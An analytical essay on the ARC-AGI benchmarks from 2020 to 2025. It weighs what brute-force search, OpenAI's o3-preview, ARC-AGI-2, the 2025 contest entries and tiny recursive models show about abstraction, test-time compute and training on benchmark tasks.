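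### What brute force could already do

In June 2024 Chollet said the first ARC contest, held in 2020, had taught him that the benchmark had no obvious shortcut. But ARC Prize later found that although no single entry solved more than 20% of the private tasks, the entries together solved 49%, using variants of brute-force program search.

The reason is probably that many of the puzzles are simple. Chollet and colleagues write that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks could often be solved with a single high-level transformation, such as objects falling down. If the programmer's list of operations includes the right one, a search has few combinations to try before it finds the answer. The search doesn't need a concept of an object or of why it might fall, because the programmer supplied the abstraction by writing the list. ARC Prize accepts that a large share of ARC-AGI-1 therefore gives little useful signal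 about general intelligence.

The pooled figure overstates what a search could achieve in practice, because it counts a puzzle as solved if any team's program solved it, and nobody could have known in advance which program to trust. Still, language models that failed in 2020 or 2023 were failing puzzles that a mechanical search could often solve, so it is doubtful that their low scores measured only a lack of abstraction. The high scores of 2024 may not measure only abstraction either. MindsAI's 55.5% exceeds the pooled result of the 2020 searches by six or seven tasks, and ARC Prize has not reported how many of the tasks MindsAI solved were among the 49 that brute force had already solved.

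## December 2024 to April 2025: the o3 result and the dispute over its cause

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, and ARC Prize announced the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores at the same event. On the semi-private tasks, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% and o1-preview 18%. OpenAI never released this version of o3. The model it released under that name in April 2025 was different and scored lower, so ARC Prize later called the December version o3-preview.

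### The December test

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports four runs, two on the semi-private tasks and two on the public evaluation tasks. In half of the runs, the model made six attempts (which ARC Prize calls "samples") at each task from the same prompt, and in the other half it made 1,024. OpenAI chose both numbers.

| Task set | Samples per task | Tokens in total | Score |
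|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private tasks | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private tasks | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| 400 public tasks | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| 400 public tasks | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

On the semi-private set, o3 took 1.3 minutes per task with six samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024. Only the six-sample run stayed within the $10,000 limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard, so its score of 75.7% took first place there.

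The higher score passed the 85% target of the ARC Prize contest, but o3-preview could not win the prize because it ran on OpenAI's servers and its code was secret. The score was also below the 97% and 98% that Chollet and colleagues report for the two people who tried the original private tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 34 of the 400 public tasks, some of them easy for people. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, picked out one in which the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn every rectangle that a line crosses blue.

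The dollar costs are a poor measure of how much computation this took because, unlike the sample and token counts, they depend on the price ARC Prize assumes per token, which it has changed twice. For the six-sample run on the public tasks, Willison recorded a cost of $6,677 on the day of the announcement, and ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772. The costs in the current table work out to about $600 per million tokens for that run and $80 for the other three. Chollet and colleagues' ARC-AGI-2 paper gives $200 per task for the smaller semi-private run and $20,000 for the larger, while the current table gives $26 and $4,560.

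On the public tasks, the average number of tokens per sample fell from 46,000 in the smaller run to 23,000 in the larger one, and ARC Prize does not explain why. On the semi-private tasks, each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so those figures are safer for estimating how much the extra computation improved the results.

### What 172 times the compute bought

ARC Prize says the larger run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, or 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. On the public tasks it rose by 8.7 points.

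Extra sampling can't explain most of the jump from GPT-4o to o3-preview. GPT-4o scored 5% and o3-preview reached 87.5%, a gain of 82.5 points, of which o3-preview achieved 70.7 with six samples. If the rate of 1.6 points per doubling of samples also held between one sample and six, a single sample would have scored about 72%. This is only an extrapolation, because ARC Prize published no single-sample score and the first few samples may help more than later ones.

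The benefit of more samples also depends on how the system chooses an answer from them. Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, understood the procedure as a vote that returns the most common answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the same in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), and noted that o1-pro reportedly worked this way. Suppose the right answer to a puzzle turns up in 10% of samples and no wrong answer turns up in more than 2%. Six samples include the right answer less than half the time, but among 1,024 samples it gets about 100 votes and wins easily. If two wrong answers instead turn up in 20% and 15% of samples, they take both of the permitted guesses, and more samples make that outcome more certain.

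Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o checked each program against the demonstrations, so it could pick out one good program among 2,048. A vote, by contrast, can't find a rare correct answer among common mistakes. If OpenAI did use a vote, then o3-preview's right answers were already among its most frequent answers on seven-eighths of the tasks. Only the larger run solved roughly 12 tasks in 100. A commenter in the forum thread *o3* argued that any one chain of thought must have had a low chance of being right on those tasks, and considered needing 1,024 of them a large amount of brute force.

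The six-sample run also used a lot of compute, about 335,000 tokens per task. An ARC grid has at most 900 cells, so a model that answers directly needs only a small fraction of that many tokens. Long chains of thought may have raised the score a great deal, even though voting added little to it.

### Did o3 search?

After the test, Chollet wrote that o3 had fixed the main weakness he had described in June 2024, which was that language models could not recombine stored programs into a new one for the task at hand.

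Chollet, who said he was speculating, suggested that o3 searches for a chain of thought that describes the steps of a solution, and then carries out those steps. In this account, the chain works as a program in ordinary language. He compared the process to Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero uses in board games to build a tree of possible moves and look further ahead along the branches that seem promising. He supposed that a second model in o3 judged which lines of reasoning were promising.

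This was close to the guided program search he had proposed in June, but he noted two differences. A computer can run a Python program on the examples to check it, while only another model can judge a program written in English, and that model may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by itself.

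Lambert thought the tree search explanation was mistaken. The larger run used about 57 million tokens per task, far too many for one chain of thought, which had led people to assume an elaborate search. Divided among 1,024 separate chains, that is about 55,000 tokens each, which is long but possible. He wrote that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL). *o3* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "is powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". One commenter in that thread first argued that only a branching search could use so much computation on a single task, but withdrew the claim after hearing about the vote.

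The token counts favour Lambert's explanation. Each sample used almost exactly the same number of tokens in both runs, as one would expect if OpenAI simply drew more independent samples. The counts don't rule out a search inside each sample, but there is no evidence for one.

OpenAI's statements also conflict with Chollet's belief that o3 relied on human reasoning data. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) quotes the company on how it developed o1. Its researchers found that a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce and improve its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people. OpenAI also said that o1 learns to notice its mistakes and try another approach when the current one fails.

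A model that tries an idea, drops it and tries another is searching in a loose sense, even if it does so in a single stream of text with no search tree and no separate evaluator. Chollet may therefore have been roughly right that o3 searches but wrong about how it does so. The difference matters because a special search procedure would be an added mechanism of the kind the missing-ingredient view predicts. If the model instead learned to search from more training on problems with checkable answers, then general training produced the behaviour.

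### What Chollet concluded about scaling

Chollet wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He concluded that architecture is everything and that making the models of 2019 to 2023 bigger would not have been enough. A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) repeated that scaling up pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) alone was not the path to artificial general intelligence.

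The results fit the claim about scaling, since even the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%. The claim about architecture is harder to defend. Lambert thought the simplest explanation for a new model only three months after o1 was that OpenAI had scaled up the same architecture and training method. If so, the new element would be a stage of training, and a defender of the general-factor view can count that as another way to raise general capability.

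The added training may also have required a strong model. Lambert quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that his group scaled up language models because smaller ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Amodei was talking about an older technique, so this is only suggestive. If the same was true of the added training, scale was necessary but not sufficient, and neither view fully explains the result.

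Chollet had doubted in June that a language model would reach 80% within a year. o3-preview passed 80% six months later, although on the semi-private tasks it needed 1,024 samples to do so. Chollet had also required that the developers not try to anticipate the test set in their training data, and it was not clear that o3-preview met this condition. He still called the result a genuine breakthrough.

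### Four possible causes

At least three things changed between GPT-4o and o3-preview. OpenAI added reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the model used more computation at test time, and the training data included ARC puzzles. The underlying language model may also have been stronger.

The best evidence for reinforcement learning as the cause of o3's ARC result is that o3 also improved on tests that look nothing like ARC, which practice on coloured grids would not explain. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished maths problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it rose from 48.9% to 71.7%. The maths result is less solid. The 25% may depend on sampling many answers, since OpenAI's chart also showed a darker bar at about 7% or 8% and did not explain the difference. It later emerged that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath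 data that its competitors lacked.

The sequence of scores is also consistent with reinforcement learning as the cause. Mike Knoop's list, which Lambert reproduces, has o1-preview at 21%, o1 at its high setting at 32%, o1-pro at about 50%, and o3-preview at 76% and 87%. The list mixes task sets, since o1-preview's 21% comes from the public tasks. With its semi-private score of 18% instead, the steps on the logistic scale up to o3-preview's six-sample score of 76% are about 0.8, 0.8 and 1.1. So o3-preview looks like a large step in a series rather than a break from it, at least if the rough figure for o1-pro is right. Test-time compute rose along with training, so the series can't be used to separate their effects.

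There is little evidence that o3 had a stronger underlying model than o1. Lambert guessed that o3's was two to five times larger, partly because o3 seemed so expensive to run. But the first published costs come to $60 per million tokens, the price of o1, so they are not independent evidence of o3's size.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 easier tasks). OpenAI staff said in public replies that these tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final model on ARC. Chollet said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC puzzles. The obvious experiment is to test the same model without training it on the 300 tasks, which ARC Prize said it had not yet done.

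Judging by earlier systems, practice on three hundred puzzles is very unlikely to explain o3-preview's whole score. The larger Llama model that Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned on ARC puzzles scored only 18.3% on the public tasks without test-time training. MindsAI combined heavy practice with test-time training and still scored 20 points lower than six-sample o3-preview on a comparable hidden set. Practice could still explain a good part of o3-preview's score, because a stronger model may learn more from the same puzzles. Comparing o3-preview with GPT-4o or o1 is unfair to the extent that OpenAI prepared only o3-preview for the test.

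### Mitchell on generalisation and cost

Mitchell called the performance amazing but doubted that it reflected what ARC was built to measure. She objected to the training on ARC tasks and to the amount of computation, which she at first described as brute force. She then said the process was closer to heuristic search, because a trained model generates each chain of thought and uses what it has learned to choose what to try.

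The best reply to the objection that o3-preview relied on sheer computation is that it solved three-quarters of the tasks with only six chains of thought per task, though using a thousand does look like brute force. The objection still partly holds at six, because the system cost more than people did. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per task, and even the $6,677 first published for the six-sample run on the public tasks comes to about $17 per task. That gap counts against the system under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency.

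She also considered 100 tasks too few for strong conclusions. If the tasks are a random sample of such puzzles, a score of 75.7% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. This makes the comparison with an average person uncertain, but it is too small to explain the 70-point gap with GPT-4o. The 400 public tasks show a similar result.

Her main question was whether o3 had learned abstractions that it could use elsewhere, and she proposed testing this with altered puzzles. The results on the hidden tasks partly answer the question, because those tasks have rules that o3-preview had not practised. They don't show whether a system that solves one puzzle about a concept such as enclosed shapes would solve ten more on the same concept. Nobody outside OpenAI could run such a test on o3-preview.

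### Marcus on the missing baseline

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* (2024), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, focused on how OpenAI had presented the result. He argued that viewers of the announcement would have thought o3 took the test without practice, as a person would, when it had trained on hundreds of public examples. Altman's remark on the broadcast that OpenAI had not targeted the test added to the confusion. Marcus also complained that the charts made the jump look bigger by leaving out other groups' scores, such as an MIT laboratory's, which fell between those of o1 and o3.

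ARC Prize's rules allow training on the public training set, and Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under those rules. But the people who took the test had no such practice, so the training matters for any comparison with them. The missing charts matter less, because o3-preview was still 28 points ahead of the MIT and Cornell system, which had scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. That score does make the field look more advanced than it did in OpenAI's chart.

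His strongest complaint was that nobody had tested a version of the model trained without the ARC data. Chollet publicly agreed that this baseline would have been valuable. The complaint is hard to answer because the experiment would have directly measured one of the disputed causes.

### Pfister and Jud on trial and error

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, criticized the benchmark itself. They argued that a small, finite set of operations can describe every ARC rule and that each task has one correct output. A solver can therefore test combinations of operations on a task's examples until one fits, a method they call massive trialling. This doesn't work for most problems outside ARC, where a person or a robot often gets only one try. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink.

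They also distinguished finding the best answer within a given framing of a problem from finding the framing itself, which they considered much harder. An ARC task comes already framed as a search for the simplest rule that turns one grid into another. They concluded that o3 owed its score to knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence, and proposed testing AI systems in varied simulated worlds that the systems know nothing about in advance.

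ARC's history supports their description of the benchmark. ARC Prize reported in the same post as the o3 scores that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could reach 81% on the private tasks. But their description of o3 is weak. They say that o3 tries out combinations of predefined operations, and they support this by quoting Chollet's speculation that it searches through a huge number of paths. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o3-preview had no list of operations and no program that tested its ideas on the examples. Six samples per task are also hardly massive trialling, unless most of the trialling happens within the chains of thought. Their objection works better as a limit on what any ARC-AGI-1 score can show than as an explanation of o3's score.

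### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) tested both on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% | Too few answers to score |
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | Too few answers to score |

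At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort, it returned only 37 answers, and 82% of them were right. That figure is not comparable with o3-preview's 75.7%, because the tasks o3 answered first were easier. It got about 30 tasks right and left 63 unanswered, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

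In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* (2025), Marcus took this as a failure to reproduce the December result. He quoted Knoop, who said that ARC Prize had spent its budget of more than $50,000 trying to complete the high-effort test. Marcus also suggested that o3's best stable score, which he gave as 56%, was no better than MIT's 61% if the two were comparable, but they are not, because the MIT figure comes from the public tasks. On the semi-private tasks, o3 scored 53% and the MIT and Cornell system, which had been trained heavily on ARC, scored 47.5%.

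ARC Prize had run the December test itself on hidden tasks, so the score did not depend on OpenAI's own reporting. But Marcus was right that nobody could repeat it. The released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI confirmed that it had also added image input, reduced the computation available at test time, and tuned the model for chat and other products. OpenAI also said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.

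The fall from 75.7% to 53% can't be used to estimate how much the ARC training raised the score, because the other changes happened at the same time, and the cut in test-time compute alone would have lowered the score. The effect of the ARC training could also have been larger than the fall, since the new model may have been better in other ways that offset part of the loss.

The released model's score is more informative than the drop. With no direct training on ARC, it scored 53%, 48 points above GPT-4o. That lead is about two-thirds as large as six-sample o3-preview's. The Decoder put the released model about 20 points above o1, another reasoning model with no known ARC training. ARC Prize wrote that systems that produce a single chain of thought usually levelled off at around 30%, and that it could not explain o3's lead as the result of scaling up earlier models. It speculated about better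 sampling, but had no information on the design.

### The four predictions in April 2025

Reasoning models, unlike base models, improved at ARC as their general capability rose. The same models that got better at maths and programming got better at ARC, as threshold catch-up requires. But their ARC scores followed a different curve from those of base models. GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored about 10%, while the small o4-mini scored 42% at medium effort. That gap is puzzling on the general-factor view unless o4-mini was also far ahead on other tasks. The missing-ingredient view explains it easily if the ingredient is training on chains of thought.

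The April results show the effect of deeper reasoning, which the December results had concealed, because the effort setting controls how deeply a model reasons rather than how many samples it draws. Going from low to medium effort roughly doubled o3's cost per task and raised its score by 12 points. For o4-mini, the cost rose by a factor of 4.6 and the score by 21 points. These costs come from ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so they are only a guide to the cost on ARC-AGI-1. On the logistic scale, which allows for the flattening near 100%, both models gained about 0.46 per doubling of compute, roughly four times the 0.11 that o3-preview gained per doubling from extra samples.

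This partly favours the targeted test-time compute reading. Test-time computation mattered a great deal, but mostly in a form that models had learned through general training and that was not specific to ARC. Its benefits were also limited. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. The longest attempts were the most likely to fail.

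The prediction about ARC-specific training remained untested. The released o3 showed that a model could pass 50% without direct training on the puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training produced most of o3-preview's score. But no one had measured how much of the remaining 20 or 30 points came from that training, or tested o3-preview on altered versions of the puzzles it had solved.

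In December 2024, Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the benchmark, even at high compute. He expected a smart person to score above 95% without training. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, the model scored under 3%.

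## 2025: ARC-AGI-2 and the return of low scores

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3-preview result. Chollet and his colleagues had started work on it in late 2021, before the first reasoning models. They kept the first version's format and its restriction to core knowledge, but changed the complexity of the rules and the way they tested the puzzles on people.

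### Building a harder set

ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every task that any program had solved in the 2020 contest, because those tasks were open to brute-force search (launch post, *ARC-AGI-2 + ARC Prize 2025 is Live!*, ARC Prize, 2025). The new tasks have larger grids, more objects and more rules, so their solutions take more steps and blind search needs much more computation.

ARC-AGI-1 had no proper human baseline on its hidden tasks, only the scores of two people. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a San Diego conference room, in 90-minute sessions of up to 34 people. Each participant received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. A task entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts.

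That rule guarantees ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, because every task that fewer than two people solved was discarded. A task that most people can't solve could still be kept. If ten people try a task that only one person in five can solve, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them will solve it.

The average participant scored 60%, according to the launch post. The later paper gives 62% for all attempts, 66% excluding the unsuitable tasks, and 75% when results are grouped by task. These figures may slightly understate ability, because anyone who looked at a task for more than five seconds and moved on was counted as having failed it.

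ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-2 as keeping the same relative ease for people. People's accuracy had been similar on ARC-AGI-1, at 64.2% on the public tasks, but they took much longer on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version, reports an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports an average of 2.7 minutes for its tasks, which would still be about five times the ARC-AGI-1 average.

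### Symbols, combinations and context

ARC Prize had studied where reasoning models went wrong, and it wrote new tasks around three weaknesses.

One difficulty was treating a shape as a symbol. In a public task of this kind, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and the solver has to colour each of the other shapes to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. Models checked for symmetries and reflections, and even identified which elements were connected, but failed to assign any meaning to the rectangles.

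Another was combining rules. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. ARC Prize found that models could reliably discover and apply one or two rules that held across the whole grid, but struggled when several rules interacted. In some tasks the steps must also be done in order, because each object's place depends on where the previous one went.

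The last was applying a rule differently depending on context. In the paper's example, the solver picks out shapes and stacks each one at the side of the grid determined by the colour of its outline. According to Chollet and colleagues, models might find the stacking rule but had trouble with the colour condition.

### The first scores

The table combines ARC Prize's launch scores with those in the paper, which date from 14 May 2025. All the AI scores are on semi-private tasks.

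| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, a base model | March | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | May | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | May | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3, medium effort | May | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects' 2024 contest entry | May | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber's 2020 program | May | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| People, on average | March | 64.2% | 60% |

ARC Prize summed up the base models' results as 0%, which is nearly right. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3%, or one or two tasks out of 120.

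Differences this small mean very little, so the ARC-AGI-2 scores from spring 2025 show that every system did badly but can't be used to rank them. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, and the results support this. ARC Prize listed o3-mini (high effort) at 0.0% in March and 3.0% in May. Icecuber's brute-force search scored higher than o1-pro at its low setting, which got 0.9%.

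The released o3 scored far below the 30% that Chollet had mentioned in ARC Prize's post on the December result, but his forecast was about o3-preview, which had much more computation available. From tasks that appear in both versions of the benchmark, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% in its cheaper setting. It thought the model might reach 15% to 20% with very high compute, at thousands of dollars per task. If so, Chollet was right about o3-preview, which would have scored well below the 30% he mentioned. ARC Prize's averages show that the typical volunteer scored far below 95%, but they don't test his claim that a smart person would score above that.

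### The case for a persisting gap

These scores are strong evidence that AI systems still lacked human-like abstraction. From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, o3 fell from 53% to 3% and people from 64% to 60%. On the logistic scale, o3 fell by 3.6 and people by 0.2. Both versions use the same grid format and the same core knowledge, so missing information can't explain the difference. Someone who can work out unfamiliar rules should score only a little lower when the rules get longer, as the volunteers did. o3's score fell almost to zero, and so did that of the ARChitects' system, which worked quite differently. Perhaps the methods of 2024 only worked on short puzzles.

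The argument is weaker than it looks because of how ARC Prize chose the tasks. Suppose a machine and a person can each solve half of a large pile of puzzles, and which ones the machine solves has nothing to do with which ones the person solves. If only the puzzles that the machine failed are kept, the machine scores zero and the person still scores 50%. If the puzzles that the person failed are then removed too, the person scores 100%, even though the two did equally well on the original pile.

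ARC Prize's selection was milder than this. According to its published procedure, it tested every task on people, but apart from removing tasks solved in 2020, it didn't drop tasks because an AI system had solved them. o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released after the launch, did no better than the models ARC Prize had studied. So the new tasks had exposed a weakness shared by that whole generation of systems rather than the quirks of a few. But this would follow from all three readings, because a new test written around the faults of current systems will produce low scores whether those faults are permanent, temporary or fixable with a better search.

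AI systems already showed this weakness on ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues sort its tasks by difficulty and report success rates of 40–60% on tasks that involve moving or changing objects, but under 10% on tasks that need several steps and some abstraction. ARC-AGI-2 consists largely of this harder kind of task. The overall ARC-AGI-1 score had obscured the weakness because that benchmark also included many simpler tasks.

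Failure rates also compound over several steps. If a model gets any one rule right 53% of the time, it will solve about 4% of puzzles that need five rules, assuming the chances are independent. That is close to o3's score, and the calculation doesn't assume any missing ability. But the same calculation predicts about 11% for people, who scored 60%, so something else must have kept their scores up. They spent much longer on each puzzle and had a financial incentive, and ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that almost nobody could do. It is hard to say whether this explains the whole difference.

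How the scores moved as models improved can separate the readings. General-purpose models took more than four years to get from zero to a fifth of the tasks on ARC-AGI-1, but made most of that climb on ARC-AGI-2 within months. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists results as of September 2025, six months after ARC-AGI-2's launch. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9%, xAI's Grok 4 16.0%, and a custom system built on Grok 4 29.4%.

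These scores do not fit the strong form of a persisting gap, in which better models stay near zero until somebody invents something new. They fit threshold catch-up better than the 2024 results did. In 2024, adding search to a model raised its position on the logistic scale more than changing the model did. In these results, the custom system raised Grok 4's position by 0.8, while the step from o3 to Grok 4 was about 1.8, or 1.3 if o3's true score was as high as 5%. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 already did a lot of reasoning on its own and the models had different budgets. ARC Prize had also published 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks in March, and any of these models may have been trained on them.

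### ARC Prize 2025

The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November, with 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Each entry had twelve hours to solve 240 hidden tasks on four modest graphics processors without internet access. This came to about $50 of computation, or 20 cents a task. No team reached the 85% score needed to win $700,000.

NVARC placed first with 24.03% on the private tasks, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. The ARChitects used a language model redesigned to handle two-dimensional grids and revise its answers. No other team reached 7%.

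NVARC was two researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters, which NVIDIA says outperformed far larger and more expensive models on the benchmark. NVARC describes three components in its public code: a pipeline that generates synthetic puzzles in several stages, and improved versions of the ARChitects' 2024 system and of a very small network, the Tiny Recursive Model. The synthetic puzzles gave the main model far more practice than ARC's public tasks could. During the contest, the main model used test-time training, as the ARChitects' system had the year before.

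The 2024 version of that system had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so its successor scored nearly ten times as high without a new principle. This is good evidence for the targeted test-time compute reading. It is also a reason not to infer from a near-zero score that a method has hit a fundamental limit. It is less clear how much each change contributed, because the practice puzzles, the system around the model and the contest's compute allowance (twice that of 2024) all changed together.

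In their report on the contest, Chollet and colleagues describe a kind of overfitting that can happen without anyone seeing the hidden tasks. If the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a reasoning model that has practiced extensively on the public tasks can adapt to the hidden ones. They believe this was happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 may have been more vulnerable than ARC-AGI-1 because ARC Prize had matched ARC-AGI-2's task sets to each other.

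In its March launch post, ARC Prize presented ARC-AGI as a way to expose gaps that scaling up would not close. But after the contest, ARC Prize (2025) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* that the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles was now mainly a matter of engineering, and that only the efficiency gap still needed new science. This largely gives up the view that the accuracy gap on this format would persist.

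The efficiency claim is hard to check using ARC Prize's measure, dollars per task. Its human volunteers cost $17 per task, and it thinks the true minimum is $2 to $5. NVARC's system was much less accurate than people but cost only 20 cents per task, so the inefficiency ARC Prize has in mind must lie in how much practice and preparation such systems need.

### Seven million parameters

The smallest successful systems of 2025 were not language models. In June, Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters and a design loosely based on the brain. Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with seven million parameters. It scored 44.6%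 on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

TRM keeps track of three things: the question x, its current answer y, and a block of working notes z. One small network with two layers updates the notes and the answer in turn:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times over

y ← f(y, z), once

The network goes through this cycle three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after every step rather than only at the end, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has.

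Jolicoeur-Martineau's two-layer network scored 87.4% on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version using about the same amount of computation scored 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks overfit when training data are this scarce, but says she has no theory to back this up.

*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes HRM's score as a challenge to the conventional wisdom that reasoning requires massive scale. TRM's scores come from the public tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from the semi-private ones, so TRM's lead over Gemini's 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 supports that challenge less than it appears to. When ARC Prize tested HRM on semi-private tasks, its score dropped from 41% to 32% on ARC-AGI-1, and it got only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. A similar drop for TRM would erase its lead on ARC-AGI-1.

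### Where the gains came from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM's brain-inspired design mattered little to its performance. Researchers removed or replaced parts of HRM one at a time, and found that a same-sized transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, scored within about five points of it.

Refinement mattered far more. Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with many rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both made only one pass during testing.

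Augmentation, the use of rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle, was also essential. HRM's developers had used 1,000 copies per puzzle. ARC Prize found that 300 did almost as well, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result.

A language model receives a puzzle's examples and test input together, whereas HRM receives only one input grid and an identifier for the puzzle and its particular rotation or recolouring. HRM learns to associate each identifier with a transformation during training, using data that include the solved examples of the evaluation tasks (though not the answers to the test inputs). It therefore can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data.

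ARC's rules allow this, and it is a form of test-time training. To find out how much HRM learned from other puzzles, ARC Prize removed all its training data except the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, and ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially similar to CompressARC, which trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time. Some of the 31% may still come from learning across the evaluation tasks. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task alone would lower HRM's score to about CompressARC's 21%.

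Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ran similar experiments on a TRM that ARC Prize had released. The model normally answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote, which gave 40% accuracy on the public tasks. A single pass over the original puzzle, without voting, gave 29.25%. Recursion added little during the test, as accuracy was already 38.25% after the first cycle and levelled off at 40.5%.

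Roye-Azar and colleagues also gave TRM the wrong identifier for each puzzle, and its score fell to zero. They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored program for that puzzle, which the small network then runs. If TRM gets its puzzles in the same way as HRM, a zero is unsurprising, because the identifier is its only link to the examples and nobody could solve an ARC puzzle from the test input alone. Roye-Azar and colleagues also say that the evaluation identifiers don't appear in the training data, which is difficult to reconcile with ARC Prize's account of HRM. They tested one trained model on ARC-AGI-1, so their results may not hold for the strongest version of TRM.

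Practice on other puzzles did reduce the computation needed to learn new ones. Training TRM took about three days on four of NVIDIA's H100 processors, far more than the contest allowed. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern describes training a model for 48 hours on 1,280 public tasks, after which it scored about 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It could then learn the contest's puzzles within the computing limits. So these networks do carry something over from one ARC puzzle to another, although there is no sign that it is useful outside ARC.

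### A high score without general ability

TRM did better on ARC-AGI-2 than o3, a model that can write software and solve advanced maths problems. TRM can't do either, and it can't attempt an ARC puzzle it hasn't seen without further training. A good ARC score is therefore not enough to show general ability, and one also has to know how the developers prepared the system. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly complains that specialised models turned a test of abstraction into an optimisation problem.

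The benchmark could still be informative about general-purpose models. A pocket calculator beats every child in a class at arithmetic, but the children's arithmetic scores are still evidence of their mathematical ability. But a company can also train a general-purpose model heavily on ARC-like puzzles, and then its score, like TRM's, partly measures the effect of that training.

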